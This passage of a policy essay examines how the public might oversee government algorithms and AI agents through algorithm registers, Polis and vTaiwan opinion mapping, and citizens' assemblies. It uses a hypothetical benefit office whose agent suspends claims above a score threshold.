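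Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first municipal registers in September 2020. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted only five entries in Helsinki's register, mostly chatbots, and three in Amsterdam's. Amsterdam's entries covered parking control, the sorting of complaints about public space, and the model for detecting illegal holiday lets that later inspired the mock letters in the Delft interviews.

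The Netherlands followed with a national register in December 2022. It began with just over a hundred algorithms from twelve public bodies, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. By 5 June 2026 it held 1,450 descriptions, about 40 per cent more than in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) also shows that some of them, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, had published nothing, while Amsterdam had 69 entries and Rotterdam 28.

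In November 2021, Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in for each tool. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports fewer than ten registered tools in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025, after the government made registration compulsory for central departments. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the British register had 133 records and the American federal inventory had 3,611.

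Compulsory registers are rare. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory list of uses and ten had a voluntary one. The American inventory rests on an executive order and a statute. The British rule, in force since February 2024, is an administrative policy with no penalty, and a department can run a tool it never registered. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but lists those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public can't see.

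The Dutch register is still voluntary. Parliament asked whether the law should require registration, and in September 2025 the responsible state secretary, E. van Marum, replied that it was too early. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that auditors could check, so that each public body would account for itself to its own elected council and then to regulators (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

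Nobody knows how many algorithms a voluntary register misses. The best-known estimate comes from the campaign group Open State Foundation, in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024). In December 2024 the Dutch register held 610 algorithms, 286 of which directly affected residents. The developers of a Dutch human rights assessment had guessed that an average public body has ten algorithms of that kind. About 1,600 public bodies would then have 16,000, so Open State estimated that the register covered less than 2 per cent of them.

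The estimate depends heavily on that guess of ten, and it includes systems still in development. But if 16,000 is roughly right, the 1,450 descriptions registered as of June 2026 would cover at most about 9 per cent, and only if all of them concerned algorithms that affect people. The Dutch Court of Audit put coverage at about 5 per cent.

### Cath and Jansen against Floridi

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the first two registers within a month of their launch. He thought fear of AI was keeping cities from using a helpful tool. He believed registers could make AI as ordinary as any other public utility by creating a culture in which human users "can watch and hence determine the behaviour of AI services". Even if the first lists were short, cities could easily add to them.

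Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on Dutch digital government, replied that the registers contained a city's least controversial systems. Welfare and policing, where Dutch algorithms had done the most harm, were missing. Campaigners had recently had to sue the state over a secretive system for detecting welfare fraud, and Cath and Jansen doubted that a voluntary register would ever have included it. They called the registers "ethics theater" because a city could list its parking software and look accountable while the public learned nothing about its other systems. They also objected to the aim of making AI seem normal, since listing systems already in use means assuming that the city should use them.

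Floridi was right that registers could grow to cover sensitive systems. At least one Dutch city now lists a tool for deciding who qualifies for welfare, and two British police forces have registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. But Cath and Jansen's doubt about fraud detection has held up fairly well. The Dutch government has told the lower house of parliament that agencies may withhold algorithms that select people for checks, or publish them without their risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to change their behaviour. Agencies must be able to justify doing so.

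Their objection to normalising AI matters most for the fourth layer, the use of the agent itself. People can influence the decision to use an agent most easily before an office has bought the system and reorganised its staff around it. The Dutch standard allows agencies to register a system before deploying it but does not require them to. Das and Guha found that 91 per cent of the Dutch records concerned systems already in operation.

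### One entry, field by field

De Troya and colleagues studied the welfare entry closely. The city, which they give a pseudonym, lists 18 algorithms in use and two that it has retired. The entry describes Avola, a rule engine that applies welfare legislation to an applicant's details. Caseworkers consult it when they decide whether the applicant is eligible.

| Part of the entry | What it reveals | What an applicant would also need to contest it |
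|---|---|---|
| Purpose and status | Caseworkers use Avola to assess eligibility for welfare; it is in use and the city rates it high risk | How the city weighs a wrongly refused claim against a wrongly granted one |
| Data | The datasets that Avola uses | What those datasets contain about her |
| Law | The legal articles that Avola applies | The coded version of those articles |
| Human role | Caseworkers have discretion over the final decision | How often they depart from Avola's result |
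| Impact assessments | The city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights | What the assessors found and what the city changed as a result |
| Objection | How to complain and how to request documents | Whether a complaint can change the tool as well as her own result |

This is a fairly good entry, and an applicant could learn from it that Avola exists, which law it applies and where to complain. Avola's purpose is clear, but a purpose is only part of an objective. Avola applies rules and has no risk score, so the conditions in the law take the place of a threshold. A lawyer could read the listed articles, but she would need the code to find a mistranslation like those Citron described in Colorado. De Troya and colleagues mention no error rates in their description of the entry.

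De Troya and colleagues then asked eight people to map the whole system around Avola in workshops, with the help of interviews and surveys. The group included city staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints against the city. The researchers analysed the maps with a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for where control could fail. Participants helped to identify several dangers that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals, a gradual decline in the tool's performance, and people being unable to contest a wrong decision, even though the entry describes the complaints procedure. An ombudsman is likely to know how such a procedure works for someone who is ill or in debt, but the register has no field for that information.

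The study involved only eight people and one system. The researchers deliberately included no welfare applicants because they expected ombudsmen and campaign groups to use a register more.

In Britain, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police registered their domestic abuse tool in 2022. They described its purpose, data sources and 46 risk factors, and promised to add an impact assessment before deploying it. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had not added the assessment or updated the entry in any other way. Outsiders learned from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

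### Whether publication disciplines agencies

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, provides the best evidence on who uses registers. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands. Some came from public bodies that publish entries, and others from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that supporters of registers expect to read them. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful, and public bodies disclosed information selectively. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), summarising her work in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, report that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

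Nieuwenhuizen did find signs that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She concluded that registers are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, which had 15 algorithms in the register in February 2026, gives a similar account. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), its staff say that registering algorithms forced the organisation to decide what counts as one and to update its internal list. The article also reports that the regulator rewords entries that might help companies evade its supervision. It is a government article that encourages other agencies to register, so it is unlikely to feature an agency that learned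 nothing from doing so.

The central government's own auditors have since checked the quality of 37 entries from ten national organisations, and published the results in October 2026. Agencies had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the more substantive fields usually departed from the publication standard. Agencies listed almost only pros in the field for weighing a system's pros and cons. They left the field for impact assessments blank in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they buy, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). This gap will matter more for AI agents if government offices mostly buy them.

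The auditors also examined how eight organisations manage algorithms in practice. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. An organisation without such an indicator doesn't know whether the system achieves its aim, so it can't report this in a register.

So publication probably disciplines agencies a little, mainly by making them review the algorithms they use. The audit suggests that it has not made them candid about drawbacks, which an opponent of a system would most want to read about. More impact assessments may appear in time, since Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that from December 2027 certain organisations will have to carry out a test before using high-risk AI systems.

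### What the formats leave out

Agencies rarely volunteer information that a register's form has no field for. Das and Guha compared these forms using 8,368 records from 17 national and international registers covering 72 countries. They grouped matching fields into 23 kinds of information, then checked which registers included each kind and how often agencies filled it in.

Every register gave each system's name and the organisation responsible, and most added a description. Only the American register had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and American registers had a field for risks, and only the French and American ones had a field for external evaluation. The American format was the broadest, with 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in 55 per cent of them on average and often left out the appeal process. Argentina's agencies completed every field, but their register had only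 five fields. The number of entries or completed fields is therefore a poor guide to how much a register helps someone contest a system.

Germany has no national register for the whole federal government. Peljto and colleagues audited the two main public platforms that list AI systems there, using a checklist drawn from a detailed proposal for a national register. Both platforms had gaps, most clearly in what they disclosed about training data and risk assessments. The platforms' operators had not all adopted the goals used in the audit, so the gaps are stronger evidence that German residents lack information than that the operators broke a commitment.

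Pi and colleagues compared the algorithm registers of Britain and China, using official documents and the registers' data. China's system, called Beian, applies to companies that offer AI services to the public. A company must submit technical details and an assessment of its own security, report changes within ten working days, and obtain approval before launch. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms. The public gets only short summaries in batches of Word documents, while the regulator keeps the rest. In Britain, anyone can search the full entries and sign up for email alerts, but no authority checks whether an entry is true.

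Pi and colleagues compared the functions of the two registers without judging how well either works. But their comparison shows that publication and control are separate design choices. China's regulator can block a launch, but residents can't see the information it has. British residents can read a great deal, but they must find someone else to act on it. Campaigners sometimes use the British register to investigate the government, and Pi and colleagues cite Amnesty International UK's 2025 report on police algorithms as an example.

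### An entry for an agent whose instructions change

A register entry describes a system at one moment, so it is a poor record of an agent whose instructions keep changing. Suppose Carol's office lowers the threshold from 85 to 70 in February, then raises it back to 85 in May after complaints. Someone who reads the register in June would see the threshold of 85 but not the one that stopped her rent money in March.

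Systems in the US federal AI inventory are already hard to track from year to year. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the same systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and agencies often renamed their systems, so the researchers matched exact names first, scored the remaining pairs by similarity, and checked the likely ones by hand. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025.

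Of 272 systems that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the equivalent high-impact class a year later. Their agencies no longer had to report on the systems' impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Most gave no reason for the change or used a template sentence. Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over, and recommend permanent identifiers, saved versions and a stated reason for every reclassification.

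For agents, the office would also have to publish the instructions and record each change to them. Britain expects a department to update its entry after a "substantive" change but lets the department decide what counts. The guidance gives three examples: a pilot going into full use, new training data, and a change in the wider process around the tool. It is unclear whether rewritten instructions would qualify. The proposal behind the German audit would date all register data and save each version. An agent's entry needs both the date a change took effect and the date it was published, because an office could change a rule in February and not disclose it until June.

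An entry for the agent in Carol's office might contain the following:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One permanent number, which stays the same if the office renames the agent or changes supplier |
| Instructions | The full current text and every earlier version, with the dates each was in force |
| Threshold | Suspend above 70 from 3 February; previously 85 |
| Objective | A missed overpayment counts as five times as bad as a wrongly stopped claim; the office reports money recovered to its ministry each quarter |
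| Errors | 1,000 suspensions last quarter, of which officials later reversed 300; an estimate of the overpayments missed |
| Reason for the change | Recoveries were below target; the head of debt recovery approved the new threshold |
| Ways to object | One address for a decision and another for the rule or the objective; whether payments continue in the meantime |

Unlike the record of Carol's own case, this entry concerns everyone and includes the office's priorities.

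The error weights are especially informative because an outsider can use them to check the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has undeclared earnings. By the office's own weights, the expected harm is 5 × *p* if it leaves her alone and 1 × (1 − *p*) if it suspends her. Suspension does less expected harm when 5*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above one in six. The office would then stop the rent money of even people who were far more likely to be innocent than not. If it instead counted a wrongly stopped claim as five times as bad as missed undeclared earnings, it would suspend only people with a *p* above five in six.

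The office would also have to publish how many of the people with each score turn out to have undeclared earnings, because Carol's score of 74 is not a probability. The tenants' group could then check whether the threshold follows from the stated weights. They could also ask the ministry to defend the weights in public, which would be hard if the weights allow five innocent people to be suspended for each guilty one.

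Agencies would object that fraudsters could use the published details to avoid detection. This is a reasonable worry about risk indicators, such as a pattern of deposits that raises the score. It is much weaker for error weights and recovery targets, and for a rule like counting wages in the month they arrive, since claimants can't choose when their employer pays them. The office could publish those. It could file the sensitive indicators with a regulator, as Chinese companies do with their technical details, and include its reasons for withholding them.

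Carol would probably never read any of this, and a tenants' group might struggle to keep up with an agent whose instructions change every week. Email alerts like Britain's would help, particularly if they showed the old and new wording side by side. But even with a perfect entry, readers would have no power to stop the agent or make the office reply.

A government could give publication more force by making it a condition of use, as China does for companies. The office would be allowed to run the agent only on the version of its instructions in the register, and any suspension under an unpublished version would be invalid. The Dutch government would need a new law for this, and it has so far declined even to require registration. Claimants would also need a court or regulator willing to cancel the invalid suspensions.

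## The view that the public should set aims online: Polis and vTaiwan

Algorithm registers mostly describe systems that are already running, and appeals come even later. Supporters of opinion mapping would involve the public earlier, while an office is still deciding what its agent should achieve. Large numbers of people would suggest online what the agent should and shouldn't do, then vote on one another's suggestions. This would give the office a list of aims that people on different sides accept.

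The public can set aims online only if people agree about more than public debate suggests. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Polis* that they do, and that ordinary politics hides this agreement. A party bundles positions on many issues, so its voters have to accept some they dislike, and a ballot measure offers only yes or no. An opinion poll can cover more, but whoever commissions it writes the questions. Small and colleagues, who include the founders of the Polis software, the best-known opinion-mapping tool, want the people who answer a consultation to set its agenda instead of the people who run it.

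Before it had an agent, Carol Hayes's benefit office could have asked the public how to check claimants' wages. A home carer might have written that wages paid late are not extra income. People who had never thought about the problem could have agreed with her, and the office would have learned of it before anyone wrote the rule that stopped Carol's rent money.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

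An organiser, whom researchers call the convener, writes a short prompt and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that people stop "wasting time on the divisive statements" when there is no reply button and they can see a live map of the crowd's opinions.

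Polis stores the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It generally leaves out participants who have voted on fewer than seven statements.

With 98 statements, each participant's votes are a point in a space of 98 dimensions. Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce these to two and draw a flat map. The first axis is the direction along which participants differ most. The second is the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference. People who vote alike end up close together on the map.

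Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

Polis then looks for groups on the map using k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest, best-separated groups. It uses only people's votes, not their jobs, incomes or parties.

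Reducing the votes to two dimensions loses a lot of information. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the two axes captured 22 per cent and 6.2 per cent of the variation in votes, so the map used to form the groups left out more than 70 per cent of it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also notes that principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree data. He considers it an open problem how to draw the map and group people in a way that represents them fairly.

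### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis can rank statements by what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

*P* = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they stop a few early votes from looking like unanimity. If only one person has voted and she agreed, the estimate is two thirds.

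Suppose 120 people answer the benefit office's question about checking wages, and Polis finds two groups. Group A has 100 people, most of them worried about overpayments. Group B has 20, most of them worried about wrongly stopped claims. Everyone votes on two statements:

- X: "The office should recover every overpayment, however small."
- Y: "An official should read a claimant's reply before her rent money stops."

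| Statement | Agree in A (of 100) | Agree in B (of 20) | Agree overall | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 4 | 78% | 91/102 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 70 | 15 | 71% | 71/102 × 16/22 ≈ 0.51 |

X wins on a simple count, but Y has a much higher cross-group score because most people in both groups accept it. A low estimate in one group lowers the product, however large the other group is. This is the main reason the method appeals to people like Carol, since claimants will nearly always be a minority of those who vote.

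But the score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose other statements, perhaps about opening hours, divided the same 120 people more sharply, and Polis split them into two groups of 60. With the votes on both statements unchanged, X might have 47 supporters in each group, while Y had 43 in one and 42 in the other. X would now lead by about 0.60 to 0.49.

The groups Polis finds are somewhat fragile. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations and was higher in most of the others. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so its groups depend on how the conversation unfolded as well as on the final votes.

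Gelauff doesn't consider either number more correct and recommends that conveners do their own analysis after voting closes. An office that wants to set an agent's aims this way should at least check that the winning statements still win when it groups the voters differently.

### vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

In 2014, students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China that the government was rushing through. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") played a leading part in these protests, known as the Sunflower Movement. At a g0v event that December, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They launched vTaiwan in 2015. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes four stages:

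1. Proposal: people bring issues to a weekly meeting. A government body and vTaiwan's facilitators must both agree to take an issue up.
2. Opinion: for about a month, organisers publish background material, officials answer questions within a week, and participants vote in Polis.
3. Reflection: stakeholders and experts discuss the results in person, while the public watches a live stream and sends in questions.
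4. Legislation: organisers turn the rough consensus into a guideline or a bill, which the government must accept or explain why it won't.

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and came into conflict with taxi drivers. In August 2015, vTaiwan took up the dispute at the request of several government departments. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 people and 98 statements. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* reports more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements. The reason for the difference is unclear.

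Two groups formed, one in favour of Uber and one, about twice as large, against it. Members of both began writing statements that the other side might accept. For example, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer, but both wanted safe rides and liability insurance.

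Seven statements won almost universal approval, according to MIT Technology Review. They included proposals for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to join several fleets and platforms. Tang took the results into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new regulations similar to these proposals.

This is good evidence that opinion mapping can influence rules. But the government had asked for help with a dispute it wanted to settle, and a benefit office that is satisfied with its threshold has much less reason to ask for such help. People also had to negotiate the details face to face.

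### What became of vTaiwan

In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, an issue on which merchants and child-safety groups had disagreed for years without a resolution. Within weeks, the participants recommended limiting online sales to certain sellers, requiring payment by credit card, and having buyers collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could turn children away. The government put these ideas into a bill by late April. Then a new president took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill never became law.

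By August 2018, vTaiwan's organisers had listed 26 cases on its website and stated that 80 per cent had led to "decisive government action". That is their own count, and the phrase could include steps well short of a new law. MIT Technology Review reported that 200,000 people had taken part, but probably far fewer voted. Participedia gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list, and puts single Polis discussions at between 350 and 2,300 participants.

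Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results. It could also keep subjects away from vTaiwan altogether. The new administration used it mainly for the digital economy, although one of g0v's founders wanted it to cover pension and labour reform. Hsu later said that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously, as quoted by Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*

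Today vTaiwan is run entirely by volunteers, without direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active contributors and events that average about 50 people. In December 2024, the group discussed the human rights risks of a fraud prevention law that had taken effect five months earlier. In March 2025, it presented findings on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, whose recommendations on a draft AI law reflected some of them. The legislature passed an AI law in December 2025, according to *Press Releases* from MODA, the digital ministry. It is unclear whether the final text included any of vTaiwan's suggestions.

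### Join and the duty to reply

Taiwan's government runs its own platform, Join, which has lasted better. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can file a proposal on Join. If the proposal gathers 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply. Officials called participation officers support the petitioners and steer the process. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, people had filed 13,853 proposals by June 2022, and 289 of them (about 2 per cent) had reached the threshold.

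One group of businesswomen petitioned to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted for years. They gathered 6,100 supporters within two weeks, and the authorities approved their proposal in March 2017.

Another petition called for caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted in the Polis discussion, and at first they split into supporters, opponents and people who thought caning too lenient. The statements that eventually won broad agreement were about prevention, and the proposals under consideration in 2018 included alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars. A petition with only a yes or no option would not have let participants move from caning to prevention.

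The main difference between Join and vTaiwan is that petitioners on Join can force a response. Carol's tenants' group could petition for the office to count wages in the month people earned them. With 5,000 supporters, it would get an answer without needing the office's permission to raise the subject, though the office could still say no. vTaiwan's volunteers evidently saw some value in this, since they took their proposal on the fraud law to Join. It passed the threshold, and they expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

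### Recent government uses

Polis spread partly because its developers made it open source in 2016, after requests from the Taiwanese government, according to Participedia. Any government can therefore run its own copy. Gelauff lists recent versions at Britain's Department for Education and in Hawaii, where the state used one to work on economic recovery and resilience. Tang has compared Engaged California, a state government platform, to Join and to an internal version of Join where public employees discuss matters such as AI's effect on their jobs.

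The public can follow the results most easily in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. The county has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025, it asked people what they wanted the area to become. Adults who lived, worked or spent time in the region could answer anonymously, Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported. Over 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to What Could BG Be?'s *We Asked. You answered*

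Volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing and public health, studied the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. Consultants combined these into nine priorities in BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. One priority includes investment in the riverfront. Redeveloping it had received over 80 per cent positive feedback, the head of the county government, Doug Gorman, said in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*

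A separate analysis by BG 2050 (2026) sorted the ideas by planning category and used a "Consensus Index" to show whether all the voting groups supported an idea or only some did. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the April plan as the basis for a new comprehensive plan, a type of document that guides zoning and public investment.

So the votes had some influence, but the volunteers, consultants and planners who handled them could choose what to emphasise. For example, the analysis calls walkability one of the clearest priorities in the dataset, but the strategic plan's short summaries of its nine priorities don't mention it. One of them does propose "complete community" planning, which could include walkability. Residents won't know whether they will get the sidewalks they wanted until the comprehensive plan comes out.

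None of these consultations set the objective of a government AI agent. The nearest precedent comes from a company, Anthropic, which used Polis to gather principles for training a language model.

### Who takes part

People who join an online consultation differ from those who don't. vTaiwan's recent participants were mostly well educated and aged 20 to 40, and Participedia suggests that vTaiwan's recruitment may leave out poorer and marginalised people. A carer who works shifts and has just lost her rent money is unlikely to spend an evening voting on statements about payroll data.

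Anonymous voting also makes cheating easier. Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who deletes it can vote again as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis because of concerns about the integrity of their votes.

Supporters can reply that the cross-group score makes exact proportions less important. Twenty claimants among 120 voters can keep the score of a statement they dislike low, whether claimants make up 5 per cent of the population or 30. But they have to take part and vote alike on enough statements for the software to group them together. Conveners can also recruit a representative sample, as Anthropic did with about a thousand American adults. That would help balance age and education, but a sample of a thousand might include only a few people whose employers pay them late.

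A benefit office has a better option because it already has every claimant's address. It could invite all claimants, let them vote by phone or at a local office, and check whether their votes differ from everyone else's.

### Who controls the question

The convener writes the prompt, chooses the opening statements and decides which of the public's statements others will see. In the conversations Gelauff studied, conveners prepared a median of 23 opening statements. About half of the conversations whose moderation policy was known used strict moderation, which hides each new statement until the convener approves it. Across 112 conversations, conveners rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements. Large conversations account for much of that figure, and the typical rejection rate was lower. Participants never learn whether a convener has rejected their statement.

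An office could use these powers to keep the public from discussing its objective. It might ask how to make its letters clearer, then reject any statement about recovery targets as off-topic. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

Some evidence suggests that moderators mostly behave well. Gelauff compared statements that moderators rejected after people had voted on them with other statements in the same conversations. The rejected statements drew less agreement, mainly because more people passed on them, and disagreement was not clearly higher. This pattern is more consistent with moderators removing confusing or irrelevant statements than with moderators suppressing unpopular views. The comparison doesn't cover statements that a convener blocked before anyone voted.

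Even well-meant editing can change what people said. vTaiwan's volunteers once used AI to remove emotional wording from participants' statements. One statement used a Mandarin word that can mean either a driver or someone who collects money for fraudsters. The AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants. An office could partly guard against such problems by letting an outside body moderate and by publishing every rejected statement with the reason for its rejection.

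### Agreement on bland statements

Nearly everyone would agree that the benefit office should be fair and accurate. The office could adopt that as its agent's aim and leave the threshold at 70.

The software may encourage such statements. In Gelauff's data, 81.7 per cent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis is designed to show people statements that already have support more often than others. After ten votes, its formula gives a statement that everyone accepted 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected, if they are otherwise equal. A bug switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026, which may eventually help researchers measure its effect. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) notes that a widely approved opinion may be one that everybody takes for granted, so a measure of consensus should also consider how much the issue matters to the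 debate.

Bowling Green's results fit this worry. About 60 per cent of the ideas won agreement from more than 80 per cent of voters. Residents broadly agreed that the county needs more affordable housing, but they disagreed about using rent regulation, mandates and taxes to achieve this. Support for bike lanes and trails was also more mixed when a project required large tax increases or took space from cars.

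The best reply is that agreement in Polis is sometimes specific. In Taiwan's conversation about Uber, participants agreed on a vague request for a fair regulatory regime, but also on the much more definite request that drivers be free to join several platforms. The map also shows where people disagree, and vTaiwan discusses the most divisive statements face to face. Conveners can also write opening statements that include a tradeoff. For example, the benefit office could ask people to vote on "An official should read every reply before a payment stops, even if the office recovers less money".

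Error weights are harder for the public to set online. Carol's office treats a missed overpayment as five times as bad as a wrongly stopped claim, and the public might prefer equal weights, or the reverse. Small and colleagues concede that Polis performs less well when people rank or prioritise options. Visits are also short in Gelauff's data, where the median first visit lasted about four minutes and fewer than one in ten people came back. People can agree in four minutes that an official should read Carol's letter, but they probably can't decide in that time how many missed overpayments are as bad as one wrongful eviction.

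## The view that citizens chosen by lot should deliberate: citizens' assemblies

Supporters of citizens' assemblies would pay residents chosen by lot to spend days on a single issue. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, spent about 40 hours working out how their county should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026).

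An assembly on Carol Hayes's benefit office could hear from the head of debt recovery, a housing lawyer and a tenant evicted after a wrongful suspension. Its members could then discuss how many missed overpayments are as bad as one wrongly stopped claim. They wouldn't need to know anything about thresholds when they arrived.

### Habermas, Fishkin and Landemore

Much of the theory comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a rule is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourses". This means imagining everyone the rule affects talking as equals, without threats or bribes, and changing their minds only when they hear a better argument. Carol's office could say that it counts wages in the month they arrive because this is simple to check. If Carol objected, the office would need a reason that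 she could accept too, and being behind on its recovery target probably wouldn't be one.

Nobody can gather everyone a rule affects. Habermas relied mainly on debate in the press and associations, which parliaments and courts would then take up. Citizens' assemblies try to come closer to meeting his test with a small group.

The political scientist James Fishkin notes that most people know little about most policies. He considers this reasonable, since one vote rarely changes anything, but it means that ordinary polls often record opinions people have barely thought about. *When the People Speak* (2009) sets out his alternative, the Deliberative Poll. Researchers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey to estimate what the whole public would think if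 it considered the issue under similarly good conditions.

Fishkin's participants answer privately and don't have to agree on anything, which reduces the pressure to conform. But Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that they get no chance to write proposals together, which he considers much harder than answering a survey. A Deliberative Poll might show the benefit office that 60 per cent of informed residents think a wrongly stopped claim is the worse error, though it would not produce a plan for changing the agent.

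In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that assemblies of 150 to about a thousand randomly chosen citizens set agendas and make laws. She argues that elections favour people with confidence, money and connections, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance to govern. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that a varied group often solves problems better than a more uniform group of cleverer people, because its members get stuck in different places. For example, a group that includes a home carer could learn from her that employers sometimes pay late, which a group of economists might miss.

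### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont shares much of Habermas's theory and thinks that giving citizens' assemblies power to decide would contradict it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that the members resemble the public only at the start. They then study the issue for days, and many change their minds, as the organizers intend. By the end, their views differ from the public's.

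Someone who stayed at home therefore can't treat the result as her own opinion, or even assume she would have come to agree with it. If 70 of 100 members end up wanting a higher threshold, she might have been one of the other 30 if she had taken part. She didn't choose the members and can't remove them. Lafont argues that if their conclusion binds her, she has to defer to it blindly.

Defenders of assemblies reply that citizens already defer to legislators and that few citizens read the bills. Lafont answers that voters can at least pick a legislator who shares their outlook and later vote her out. This fairly distinguishes an assembly from a parliament, but it is a weaker objection to an assembly on a government AI agent. Carol's neighbours didn't elect the head of debt recovery who approved the threshold of 70, and most have never heard of him.

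Another reply is to let the public make the final decision by referendum. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. But a government is unlikely to hold a referendum on a benefit office's error weights, and it would have to hold another whenever the office wanted to adjust them.

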